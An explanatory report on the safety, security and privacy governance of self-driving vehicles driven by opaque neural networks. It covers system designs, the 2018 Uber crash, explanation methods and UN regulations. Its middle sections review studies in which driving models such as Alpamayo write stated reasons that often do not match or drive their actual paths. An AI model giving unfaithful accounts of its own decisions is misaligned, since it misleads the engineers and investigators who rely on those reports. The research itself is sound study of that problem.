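# Governing the safety, security and privacy of self-driving vehicles whose decisions their makers cannot fully explain

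## What kind of machine drives the car, and what about it cannot be explained?

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle driven by a computer system, which engineers and regulators call an automated driving system (ADS). An ADS is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while switched on, with no human watching the road. UN News (2026), reporting on a new United Nations regulation for such vehicles, lists steering, accelerating, decelerating and signalling among the tasks. The system must also watch the road and judge what the people on it are about to do, which is harder. Robotaxis are the most familiar example. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers in several US cities with nobody at the wheel.

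In the early decades of self-driving cars, programmers wrote most of the rules by which the cars drove. Large neural networks have now replaced many of those rules. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers automatically, over many rounds, until the outputs look like good driving. Engineers do not pick the individual numbers and cannot simply read the reason for a decision off them. This makes the system opaque, meaning that people cannot tell why it behaved as it did, or cannot predict what it will do.

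SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a vocabulary maintained by an association of automotive engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels. Level 0 is no automation. At Level 1 (driver assistance) the system controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 (partial automation) it controls both. At both levels a human watches the road and remains the driver. At Level 3 (conditional automation) the system performs the whole driving task, but a human must take over on request. Level 4 (high automation) doesn't need that human but works only within set conditions, and Level 5 (full automation) has no such conditions. Only Levels 3 to 5 count as an automated driving system (ADS). The levels record the roles that the designers intended for human and machine, so they don't measure how well a car drives or describe what either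 does in practice. Someone who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver under SAE's definitions.

The conditions for which the maker designed the system, including roads, places, speeds and weather, are called its operational design domain (ODD). An ODD can be very small. The test car that Uber ran in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 could drive itself only on designated routes that the company had mapped beforehand, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and on the night of its fatal crash it was driving an 11.2-mile loop. A narrow ODD reduces the number of situations for which a maker has to answer, because the company can keep its cars off motorways and out of the snow, but it cannot stop people from crossing the street in the wrong place.

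### One decision through three designs

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road and the car has to yield. How the car comes to yield, and how much of that process anyone can reconstruct, depends on its design.

The older design is a chain of separate modules. A perception module detects and classifies a pedestrian, a prediction module extrapolates her path, a planning module chooses a path for the car, and a control module turns that path into braking and steering. In their survey of the field, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) say this division gives each module a clear technical objective and makes failures fairly easy to interpret. If the car fails to yield, engineers can check each module in turn and find the one that went wrong.

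The Tempe crash shows that such a search can trace a failure through identifiable steps to the rule at fault. On 18 March 2018 the Uber car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB established from the car's data that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and as a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left it registered that a collision was imminent, too late for its brakes to prevent one, and the design left any emergency action to the human operator, who had been looking down at a phone. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes the rules behind these errors. The software could classify someone as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk.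 It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along the neighbouring lane and that an unknown object would stay still. Each time the classification changed, it treated Herzberg as a new object and lost the record of her earlier movement.

Companies moved away from modular designs even though they could read them well. Guan and colleagues blame the connections between modules. A perception module may score well on a detection test that has little to do with planning, and the planner never receives the information that module discards. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that separate modules for pedestrians, tracking cars and traffic lights became unmaintainable at scale. Tesla also gave up its modular code. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy,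 concedes that the modular approach was much easier to debug, but says that "codifying human values was really difficult". Programmers struggle to write down judgements that drivers make all day, such as how long to wait for someone hesitating at the kerb.

An end-to-end model is a single neural network, trained as a whole to turn sensor input into a planned path or controls, with no hand-written interfaces between its parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes a small research example. Its network takes in one 512-by-512-pixel image from a front-facing camera and four seconds of the car's own position, velocity and acceleration. From these it calculates 50 candidate paths, each made up of 20 positions over the next five seconds. If a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, some paths might stop short of her and others might continue, but nothing in the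 output identifies her as a pedestrian or as anything else. If the car fails to yield, the engineers can inspect the inputs, the paths and the very large number of multiplications between them, but they would need experiments to find out whether anything inside the network represents her.

Commercial systems are far bigger. Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a single end-to-end network that takes images from several cameras, according to KOCPC's *How does Tesla achieve full self-driving?* (2025), which reports on a talk by Elluswamy. According to one viewer's notes on the talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, the network takes in about two billion tokens (small units of data, such as a patch of five by five pixels) and produces two, the next steering and acceleration commands. The notes are an informal source, but the input figure is plausible, because seven five-megapixel cameras running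 at 36 frames a second yield about 1.5 billion such patches in 30 seconds. According to the notes, Tesla also listed interpretability and safety guarantees among the main challenges of the approach.

Waymo's design keeps some of the divisions between components found in older systems but trains the components together. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a large model, the Waymo Foundation Model, with two components that take in the scene. The Sensor Fusion Encoder quickly combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) readings. The Driving VLM is a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and then tuned on its own driving data. It is meant for scenes where the meaning of what is ahead matters more than the geometry. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning ahead, and the VLM can supply a signal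 to turn back even though the lanes around the vehicle may be physically clear. A third component, the World Decoder, uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate paths for the car.

When the pedestrian steps out, this design produces a readable list of objects with their attributes and a readable map of the road layout. It also produces embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose format emerged in training. Understanding AI, inferring from an earlier Waymo paper, suggests that the numbers for a pedestrian might encode the position of her head, arms and legs, although no programmer specified this. Engineers can compare the object list with what was really in the street to check whether the encoder found her. If it did and the car still drove on, the problem arose later, when the decoder combined the readable and unreadable inputs, and the object list will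 not show why. Engineers can therefore learn much more than they could from a single network, but much less than they could from the Uber log. Waymo also has an independent onboard validation layer that checks every proposed path before the car follows it.

The full Foundation Model is too large to run in a car. Waymo adapts it into three large "teacher" models, then distils each into a smaller "student", a network trained to reproduce the teacher's behaviour with less computation. The Driver plans the car's path, the Simulator generates traffic in which to train and test the Driver, and the Critic reviews driving logs and flags poor behaviour. Waymo turns the flagged episodes into improved examples for the next round of training, and tests the result in simulation before release. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* reports that the newest simulation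 model can also replay a scene with a different action by the car, but notes that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluations with it. Waymo says it uses a Critic because the Driver would otherwise be "grading its own homework". That is a fair reason, but all three models derive from the same Foundation Model. If that model represents some kind of pedestrian badly, the Driver could fail to detect such pedestrians, the Simulator could fail to generate them, and the Critic could fail to flag the Driver's mistakes.

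Company marketing makes the labels for these designs sound more precise than they are. Guan and colleagues call "end-to-end" an overloaded term and apply it to many systems that keep structured intermediate results, so long as training shapes those results around the final driving behaviour. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov makes the same point in Understanding AI, saying that the phrase describes a way of training that can also be used for modules. By this usage Waymo's system is end-to-end. The companies still disagree sharply about relying on one undivided network, and Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). For anyone trying to account for a decision, it is more useful to ask which intermediate results a person can read, and whether the final path depends on them,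 than whether the system is called end-to-end.

### What "explain" can mean

People who ask for an explanation of a self-driving car may want different things. A crash investigator wants to know why the car made one decision. An engineer new to the project wants to know how the system works in general, including its parts, its training data and what it optimises. Someone deciding whether to allow the car in a new city wants to know what it will do there, in conditions it has not met before. These questions are easy to confuse, and a good answer to one may not answer the others.

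After the crash, investigators could explain, almost to the tenth of a second, why Uber's car had not braked. Its engineers knew how it worked in general, but they had not foreseen what it would do when someone crossed in the middle of a block. WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". It seems that anyone who read the crosswalk rule and thought about a mid-block crossing could have predicted the result, which is a real advantage of hand-written rules. A learned network has no crosswalk rule to read, so the maker will probably have to find any similar blind spot by testing, which means thinking of the situation first or meeting it by chance.

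A general description can also exist without the other two. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* specifies its network down to the constants that rescale the image's colours, but a reader who understands all of this still cannot say why a particular image leads to a particular set of paths.

Crash records support a different kind of claim, about how well a car drives. Waymo publishes a running comparison of its cars with human drivers, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77 for the same areas. They had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where the benchmark implies 93. The analysis is Waymo's own, although it rests on crash reports that US regulators require, and the company says that no perfect comparison of human and automated driving exists.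 The gap is large even with a generous allowance for error. Based on this record, we would expect about one injury crash or none over the next million miles in the same cities under similar conditions. We could not use it to predict which pedestrian a car will fail to avoid, or to explain why it yielded to the others.

A self-driving system can drive better than people without making decisions they can explain, and the reverse is also true. People could explain the decisions of Uber's software, but it drove badly. They can only partly explain those of Waymo's software, which, on this evidence, injures far fewer people than human drivers do.

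### Where the opacity comes from

The people who built these cars understand some of what outsiders cannot explain about them. The standard classification of this opacity comes from Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), an article about spam filters, credit scoring and similar systems. Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical expertise, and the nature of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they have to operate.

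All three occur in self-driving. Because of secrecy, Understanding AI had to guess at Waymo's object representation from an older paper, and could find no details of the "safety expert sub-system" in a diagram from Wayve, a British developer of end-to-end models. Companies could fix this by disclosing the details, at least to a regulator bound to confidentiality. People in and around the car usually lack expertise. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), a study based on interviews with 16 US drivers of semi-autonomous vehicles, found that they develop elaborate folk theories of why the car does what it does, while the vehicles' design gives them no meaningful way to contribute what they know. A pedestrian who encounters the car once has even less to go on than these drivers, who watch it every day.

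Learned models are opaque even to experts who have full access to them. Waymo's engineers have the code, the logs and every number in the network, and they know the subject as well as anyone. But they cannot read the meaning of an embedding the way they could with a line of hand-written code.

*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026), a study of the European Union's approval rules, adds a fourth form of opacity, which arises when behaviour emerges from interactions in open, physical surroundings. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian, who takes this as an invitation and steps out. She then hesitates, and the car begins to move again. That outcome depends on how each reacts to the other. Guan and colleagues describe a related mechanism in networks that learn by imitating human drivers. A small departure from what a human would have done puts the car in a position that is rare in the training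 data, where the network's next output is likely to be worse, and the errors can build up into a collision. Even a complete understanding of the network would therefore leave part of the car's behaviour unknown, because that part depends on the car's surroundings. This is also why Waymo wants simulated traffic to react to the car. In a plain replay of recorded data, the other vehicles move as they did when they were recorded, whatever the car does.

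### Safety, security and privacy

Opacity gets in the way of three kinds of protection that call for different controls and often fall to different departments of a company.

In engineering, safety concerns harm that happens without an attacker, as when a car fails to yield because its software misjudged the scene. Opacity makes safety harder to ensure because the maker cannot list in advance the situations in which the network will fail, and cannot easily confirm that a fix has removed the cause of a failure.

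Security concerns harm that someone causes deliberately, for instance by breaking into the car's software or altering a road sign so that the network misreads it. The network's opacity helps the attacker, who needs only one misleading input and can find it by trial and error. The maker cannot find every such input by inspecting the network, and may mistake the resulting crash for an ordinary error.

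The privacy risk is the misuse of personal data, which a car's cameras collect from its passengers and from everyone it passes. Once a company has trained a network on these recordings, the network's opacity makes it hard to tell what it has retained about a particular person, and even harder to remove that information.

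## Can a driving decision be explained after the fact, or by the model itself?

If a self-driving car fails to yield to a pedestrian, its maker's engineers can examine the camera recordings, the planned path and every number in the network to find out why. They can use these to build an explanation from outside the model, by changing the network's inputs and observing how the path changes. Some newer driving models also write their own reason before they plan a path.

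An explanation of a driving decision can sound right and still be wrong, whether it is produced after the fact or by the model itself. An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the decision. Suppose a car slows, and the explanation given is that a pedestrian was standing at the kerb. If the car would have slowed anyway for the bend behind her, the explanation is unfaithful, even if she was there. To test it, engineers have to find out what the car would have done without her.

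### Explaining a decision from outside

The simplest method is to map which pixels mattered. Engineers calculate how far the planned path would shift if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and colour the image accordingly. Or they cover one patch of the image at a time and record how far the path moves. Surveys of explainable driving from 2021 featured such maps prominently, when few driving networks could write about a scene. The maps are still quick to make, and if one highlights the area around a pedestrian, the path was sensitive to something there.

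These heat maps do not establish what the network responded to. A bright area over a pedestrian may also include the stripes of a crosswalk, and the network may be responding to the paint rather than the person. If so, the car could fail to yield where there is no paint. A dark area is also ambiguous, because a small change in brightness there may not affect the car's path even if removing the pedestrian would change it completely.

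Other explanations come from readable intermediate outputs, such as the object list in Waymo's design. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 171 papers on reasoning in driving models, describes many such outputs, including boxes around objects, maps of occupied space and predictions of what the cameras will see next. These represent distances and positions more precisely than words do.

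Like Waymo's object list, they show what the system found, but not whether the path depended on it, unless the planner receives no other input. Tang and colleagues warn that a predicted image may also look realistic but lose the geometry that safe control needs, so its realism is poor evidence that it helped the car to drive.

Engineers can get closer to a cause by rerunning a recorded scene with one thing changed. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that changes lanes when a fallen tree blocks its lane. If the tree caused the lane change, the car should carry straight on when engineers erase the tree from the images and run the network again. If it still changes lanes, the tree did not make the difference.

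In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) had five people rate three tools for erasing objects from images, and chose one that also removes an object's shadow and reflections. They then discarded any scene in which traces remained, such as the red glow of a tail light after the vehicle had been erased. Some driving networks start from random numbers and can plan slightly different paths for the same scene, so the researchers used the same random numbers before and after each edit.

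A rerun of this kind is the strongest of the three methods because it shows that the path in this scene depended on this object. It doesn't show how the network processed the object, or whether a different pedestrian at the same kerb would have had the same effect. It can also miss a cause when another cause would have the same effect. If a car is waiting at a red light while someone crosses in front of it, it will keep waiting if engineers erase only the light or only the person, although both are good reasons to wait.

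The method is also least convenient for explaining failures, which is what a maker most needs it for. When a car has failed to yield to a pedestrian, erasing her from the scene may change nothing, which only confirms that she had no effect. The engineers then have to think of possible causes themselves, such as her clothing, her position or the light, and change them until the car yields.

### Models that write a reason before they act

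A vision-language-action model (driving VLA) is a driving model that takes in images, can write text about the scene, and outputs a path. These models appeal to anyone who has to account for a decision, because the reason comes with the decision, in plain words. Researchers have studied the Alpamayo models from the chipmaker NVIDIA more than most, partly because anyone can download them.

NVIDIA's paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a network that receives images from several cameras and a record of the car's recent motion. The network writes a sentence that names a manoeuvre and its cause, for example that the car should stop to yield to a pedestrian in the crosswalk. A second component, the path decoder, then starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a path of 64 positions, covering a little over six seconds. The decoder receives both the sentence and what the network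 has computed from the images and the motion record.

This last detail matters a great deal, and a line of probability notation shows why:

p(text, path | scene) = p(text | scene) × p(path | text, scene)

The model first generates a text from the scene, then generates a path from both the text and the scene. Because the decoder also receives the scene, it can work out the path from the images alone, and the text may make no difference. If the decoder received only the text, all its information about the road would have to come from the text. The text would then affect the path, but it would also have to specify every distance and curve, which a sentence can't do.

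Another reason for caution is that the model learned to write reasons from examples attached to recordings of human driving. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, human labellers marked what was relevant in the two seconds before a decision, watched the next six seconds to see what the driver did, and wrote a sentence connecting the two. GPT-5, a language model, did the same job for most of the data. The labellers followed strict rules and could not cite causes that appeared only later in the recording, but each sentence is still an outsider's reconstruction of why the driver acted that way. A network trained to imitate such sentences learns to write plausible reasons, which is different from learning to report on its own calculations.

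The reasons are often wrong about the road as well. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, collected 150 pairs of text and path from the newer Alpamayo 1.5 and judged a third of the texts unreliable. Most of the unreliable texts misdescribed the scene. One gave a car directly ahead as the reason for keeping distance, but that car was in the next lane. The texts were reliable in 61 of 75 cases of lane keeping but only 16 of 42 lane changes. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so these rates do not measure how often the text would be wrong in ordinary traffic.

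An explanation can be wrong about the road and still give the real reason for a decision. If a car brakes because its network wrongly detected an animal on the road, an explanation that cites the animal correctly identifies why it braked, which an engineer would want to know. An explanation that describes the street correctly but misstates why the car chose its path is more dangerous, because nobody has cause to doubt it.

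Foutter and colleagues also distinguish reasoning that improves the driving from reasoning that reflects the decision. They compared versions of Alpamayo from before and after a stage of reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that score well. Across 200 scenes, the later version often planned better paths even where its text had stayed the same or got worse, so better driving does not show that the reasons have become more trustworthy.

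### How to test a written reason

The easiest check is whether the car did what the text announced. If the text gives the real reason for the car's action, the two must agree, but agreement is weak evidence because the text and the path both come from the same images. A red light may produce the sentence "stop for the red light" and, separately, a path that stops. Yu and colleagues mention an experiment in which Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed the sensor inputs of Alpamayo-R1 and found that the path moved 5.3 times as far when the text also changed as when it stayed the same. This could happen because the text guided the path, or because large disturbances changed both.

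To separate these possibilities, researchers change only the text. They let the model write its reason, replace it with a different one, and have the decoder plan the path again using the same images, motion record and random numbers. If replacing "stop for the pedestrian" with "the road is clear" leaves the path unchanged, the meaning of the text had no influence on the path.

The test needs controls, since a network may react to any unfamiliar string of words. Researchers can reinsert the model's own text, which should change nothing, or insert a paraphrase, which should change very little. They can also insert a row of dots or the same words in random order, to see whether the path depends on the text's meaning or merely on its presence. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of action policies that can abstain from acting, found that edits to the reasoning had an effect mostly because they disturbed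 its format, and that its content mattered little. Rewarding the model in training for depending on its reasoning produced no measurable gain in faithfulness. The researchers suspect that such a reward teaches a model to depend on having some text there, regardless of its content.

The other approach is to remove an object from the images, as described above, and have the model write a new text and plan a new path. This shows whether the text and the path both respond to the change. On its own, it can't show that the path followed from the text, for the same reason that agreement between the two can't.

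### Three tests of Alpamayo 1.5

Three studies from 2026 applied such tests to Alpamayo 1.5 and came to very different conclusions.

In *VLADriveBench* (2026), Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber ran Alpamayo 1.5 in CARLA, a driving simulator, along an empty city street with a green light. Replacing the model's text with a sentence about a stationary car blocking the lane shortened the path planned for the next two seconds by 0.39 m. A sentence about a pedestrian in the lane shortened it by 0.35 m, and one about a clear road lengthened it by 0.08 m. Putting the model's own text back in did not change the path.

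They report a Cohen's d of about -1.0 for the two shortenings. Cohen's d is a difference divided by the spread of the measurements, and values beyond 0.8 in either direction are conventionally considered large. These figures compare plans that the car did not carry out. In a second experiment, the car drove the altered paths, and the researchers inserted the same sentence at every step. After 5.9 seconds, the car with the false obstacle in its text had travelled 20.1 m less than normal, about a third of the route.

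In another case from the study, the model's stated reasons were false but apparently did influence its driving. Alpamayo 1.5 kept getting stuck on an empty suburban street while its text cited speed bumps and animals that were not there, and it failed to finish the route in all four attempts. When the researchers replaced the text with an instruction to accelerate on a clear road, it finished every time.

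ORION, another driving VLA, answers three questions about the scene in writing before it plans. Its paths agreed with its text more consistently than Alpamayo's did, yet when Nguyen and colleagues inserted text about a pedestrian blocking the lane, its planned path became longer. They then took text that ORION had written before braking and inserted it throughout a drive, which shortened the planned path by 0.44 m on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 m, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 m. So the text affected ORION's path, but not through its meaning.

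*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether driving models understand cause and effect in street scenes. The researchers put 7,285 questions about recorded scenes to 13 models. In a typical scene, the car is moving off at a green light, a pedestrian is standing beside the crosswalk and a van is parked at the side. A model should recognize that the light affects the car now, that the pedestrian would affect it if she stepped out, and that the van is irrelevant.

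Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model that does not specialise in driving, scored highest, at 70.6%. Alpamayo 1.5, which grew out of the Cosmos-Reason line, scored 36.9%, worse than the 45.8% expected from guessing. Some of that shortfall may be due to formatting, because the researchers marked an answer wrong if their program could not read it. The score measures how well a model answers questions about causes, which does not establish whether the model's own text affects its path.

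Chembu and colleagues ran a much smaller experiment on a single scene, in which the car accelerates through a green light. They replaced the model's text with each of five reasons, which called for caution, emergency braking, acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. Alpamayo 1.5 planned nearly the same path each time, even when the researchers masked the camera images and the motion record so that the text was its only information about the scene. They concluded that the text did not guide the car's planning.

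Manalu and colleagues at KAIST in South Korea tested four driving VLAs on recordings of real roads. They edited each model's text in several ways and measured how far the planned path moved, averaged over its whole length. They then subtracted the movement caused by merely paraphrasing the text. The table gives the results in metres for the three models tested on the same 349 driving events. The last row shows what happened when they blanked the cameras and left the text unchanged.

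| Change | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo-R1 | AutoVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 0.005 | 0.219 | 0.667 |
| Replace it with dots | 0.098 | 0.027 | 0.440 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.475 | 0.070 | 0.112 |
| Rewrite it to state a different decision | 0.639 | 0.483 | 0.261 |
| Negate the decision with a fixed template | 0.600 | 0.101 | 0.037 |
| Blank the cameras | 3.28 | 3.24 | 2.58 |

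For Alpamayo 1.5, the three edits that changed the text's meaning moved the path 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did, while deleting the text had almost no effect. This is probably because correct text adds little to what the decoder already gets from the images, whereas false text introduces something new. AutoVLA showed the reverse pattern, with its path moving most when the text was missing or meaningless and much less when it was coherent but wrong.

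The same researchers also checked whether the cars went in the direction given in their unedited text. For every scene in which the text committed the car to the left or right, they checked which side the path ended on. Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes, about as often as expected by chance. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes from another dataset, and in 66 of 74 from the dataset used for Alpamayo.

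### How far the results conflict

Of the three studies, one reports that Alpamayo 1.5's text strongly influences its path, one that the influence is weak, and one that there is none. The strong and weak results are fairly close, but they were judged against different baselines. Nguyen and colleagues compared the shift with the normal spread of the measurements, which was small, so a shift of less than half a metre counts as large. Manalu and colleagues compared it with the effect of blinding the car, which is so large that almost any other effect looks small beside it.

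The two results are easier to compare as rates of braking. A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* falls ½*at*² behind its unbraked position after *t* seconds, so a shortfall of 0.39 m after two seconds corresponds to about 0.2 m/s². In the KAIST study, the end of the path, 6.4 seconds ahead, moved by up to 2.1 m, which corresponds to about 0.1 m/s². The second figure is very rough because it includes sideways movement and averages over many kinds of edit. Drivers slowing for a traffic light brake at roughly 2 m/s², so in both studies a false reason shifted a single plan by perhaps a tenth or less of what full compliance would require.

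The researchers produced the 20.1 m by inserting the same false reason at every step, and each new plan probably started from the lower speed that the last one had produced. Something similar could happen on the road if a model misread a scene in the same way for several seconds, but a momentary misreading would have a much smaller effect.

The scenes also differed. An empty simulated street gives Alpamayo no reason to do anything other than what the text says. Alpamayo had also learned from real roads, so it probably read the simulated images less well than usual, and Nguyen and colleagues therefore call their figures upper bounds. They tested the influence of visual evidence by placing obstacles in the simulated road and inserting false text that the way was clear. When a stopped car filled the lane, Alpamayo 1.5 still stopped. When a pedestrian was near the kerb, it drove into her in all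 four trials, and when she was in the middle of the lane, it did so in three of four. Without the false text, it had stopped every time. The text seems to matter most where the images are least clear. An average over real recordings, which contain both clear and unclear scenes, would hide this.

The finding that the text had no influence is harder to reconcile with the other results. Chembu and colleagues judged the effect by looking at plotted paths, so they may have missed a shift of half a metre on a path tens of metres long. The visible green light may also have outweighed the text. Neither explains why the text still had no effect after they masked the images and the motion record, when its influence should have been greatest. The inserted text may never have reached the path decoder. Their method can work, because the paths of another driving VLA, OpenREAD, did spread out once the images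 were gone, but OpenREAD is a different network. The finding of no influence rests on one scene and five texts, while the evidence of influence comes from hundreds of scenes and two independent laboratories, so the better-supported view is that Alpamayo 1.5's text has some influence on its path.

The figure of 71 of 155 for stated against actual direction is also probably too pessimistic, because Manalu and colleagues describe no adjustment for the shape of the road. If the text says the car will move slightly left within its lane, and the car does so on a right-hand bend, it will still end up to the right of where it was heading and would count as contradicting its text. Yu and colleagues pointed out this problem and judged each path against the lane. Of the 100 pairs whose text they had found reliable, 74 matched. Their sample included every kind of manoeuvre, so the two rates are not directly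 comparable.

AutoVLA's much better score deserves some suspicion for a different reason. The model receives a driving instruction along with the images. If the instruction is to turn left, the text and the path can both follow it without any connection between them. That would fit the table, in which changing the meaning of AutoVLA's text had little effect on its path. In the Uber study, ORION's actions also matched its text well even though the text had little effect on them. The studies' most useful finding, on which they agree, is that the models whose actions best matched their text were also the ones whose text had the least effect on their actions.

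### What a manufacturer can use the text for

The best-supported use of written reasons is in training. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that a model trained to write reasons planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than one trained on paths alone, and left the road 35% less often in simulation. These are NVIDIA's own figures. The benefit does not depend on the reasons reflecting how the model actually decides. Tang and colleagues suggest that text may be most valuable as a training aid of this kind. Several recent models learn from written reasons and then drive with shortened ones or none, which lets them decide faster but leaves little or nothing to read afterwards.

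Engineers can also use the text to decide what to test. If a car swerved and the text gives a truck as the reason, they can erase the truck from the recording and rerun the scene for evidence of whether the truck mattered. Crash investigators should likewise treat the text as a lead to check. A company that quoted the text to explain a crash would be relying on a sentence that, on present evidence, had at most a modest influence on what the car did.

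Mismatches between the text and the path can also help identify unsafe driving. Among the reliable texts that Yu and colleagues examined, 7 of the 26 paths that departed from their text were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that followed it. The researchers built a monitor to flag such departures while the car is driving. The numbers are small, however, and a path can match its text and still be unsafe.

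Passengers are a harder case because someone who reads on a screen that the car is slowing for a pedestrian will take this as the reason. A company could show what the system has detected, which the company can check against recordings, and give no reason for the car's action until it has tested that reason.

There are some signs of progress in training models to give faithful reasons. Alpamayo 1.5 went through reinforcement learning meant to bring text and action together, while the public version of Alpamayo-R1 did not, and the newer model's path responds more consistently to changes in meaning. Nguyen and colleagues note that Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language component and more training data, so reinforcement learning may not explain all of the improvement. Foutter and colleagues trained a separate network to check whether each step of the reasoning fits the one before, from the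 scene through to the path, and rewarded the driving model for passing. Its faithfulness score was 4% higher than that of the best existing method. They acknowledge that a model could pass every check and still compute its path in a way that its stated reasoning doesn't reflect.

If the text is more closely connected to the path, a mistake in the text can more easily become a mistake in the driving, as it did when Alpamayo 1.5 hit pedestrians it would otherwise have stopped for. A looser connection reduces this risk, but the text then explains less. Nguyen and colleagues found no model that avoided both problems. A maker that wants to rely on written reasons therefore has to measure how strongly they affect the path in the kinds of scene where the car will drive, and repeat the measurement whenever it retrains the model.

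## What do regulators require in place of an explanation?

Regulators want to know whether a manufacturer looks for risks and controls them, how the car behaves in tests, why the company believes the car is safe, and what goes wrong on the road. None of the main rulebooks for self-driving vehicles appears to require the manufacturer to explain how its driving model reaches a decision. Manufacturers have to supply much the same evidence whether they use readable modules or one undivided network.

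The broadest of these rules come from WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulation. On 24 June 2026 it adopted two closely related texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26.

### Who has to follow the UN rules, and from when

There are two texts because there are two treaties. Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, most of whose members use type approval, which means an authority must approve a vehicle model before it goes on sale. Other members recognise that approval. The GTR falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries that don't use type approval, chiefly the United States. Much of the content is the same, and chapters 4 to 6 of the GTR correspond to chapters 6 to 8 of the Regulation.

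As of early December 2026, Regulation No. 185 binds nobody. The United Nations (2026) sent governments formal notice of it on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the Regulation would count as adopted and enter into force around 30 January 2027, except in countries that have objected or have said that they will not apply it yet. In June, UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month. The Regulation will not by itself admit any driverless car to public roads, because national authorities still have to issue the approvals, as electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) points out.

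The GTR places fairly loose duties on governments. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, each member of the 1998 agreement should start bringing all or part of the text into its own law. A country that finds it cannot do so gives its reason in writing. An American manufacturer therefore has no obligations under the GTR until NHTSA turns some of it into a US rule.

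### How safe the car has to be

Paragraph 3.1 of the GTR requires an ADS to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the makers of most cars sold in the US, objected in comments to NHTSA that the paragraph sets no baseline and no method for showing that a car meets it.

The drafters have since left the method to the manufacturer. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN papers on vehicle regulation, each manufacturer should explain how it defines such a driver and applies the definition, under draft guidance from July 2026. One company might compare its cars' crash rate with that of suitable human drivers. Another might describe how a careful driver would treat a pedestrian hesitating at the kerb, and test whether its car does the same. The guidance does not treat either approach as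 better, so two cars could meet the same requirement by different standards, and the authority has to judge each manufacturer's standard as well as its car. Both approaches work for an opaque system because they assess only its outward behaviour.

Other requirements are more specific. Paragraph 6.1.2.1 of the Regulation forbids the ADS to cause collisions, and 6.1.2.6 requires it to obey traffic rules. Paragraph 6.1.2.3 forbids unreasonable disruption of traffic, which prevents a car from avoiding most collisions by driving very slowly and stopping for everything.

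The Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers the ban on causing collisions unachievable, because sensors get blocked, other people behave unpredictably and cars need distance to stop. It would prefer to require the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that society currently judges unacceptable. This is also the GTR's general principle. The objection has some merit, but the ban covers only collisions that the ADS causes. A car that cannot stop for someone who jumps out from behind a van has arguably not caused the crash. Applying the ban therefore requires someone to work out what caused the crash, which can be difficult when the ADS's decisions cannot be fully explained.

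### What evidence the manufacturer supplies

Japan's representative, who co-chairs the drafting group, told WP.29 that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case and its monitoring of cars in service. The remark appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

A safety management system (SMS) is the set of policies, roles and processes a company uses to find and control safety risks over a vehicle's life. Under paragraph 8.1.5.1, assessors look at the company's written safety policy, including its principles, recognition of risks, organisational structure and ways of engaging staff in a culture of safety. Later paragraphs cover training and internal and external communication.

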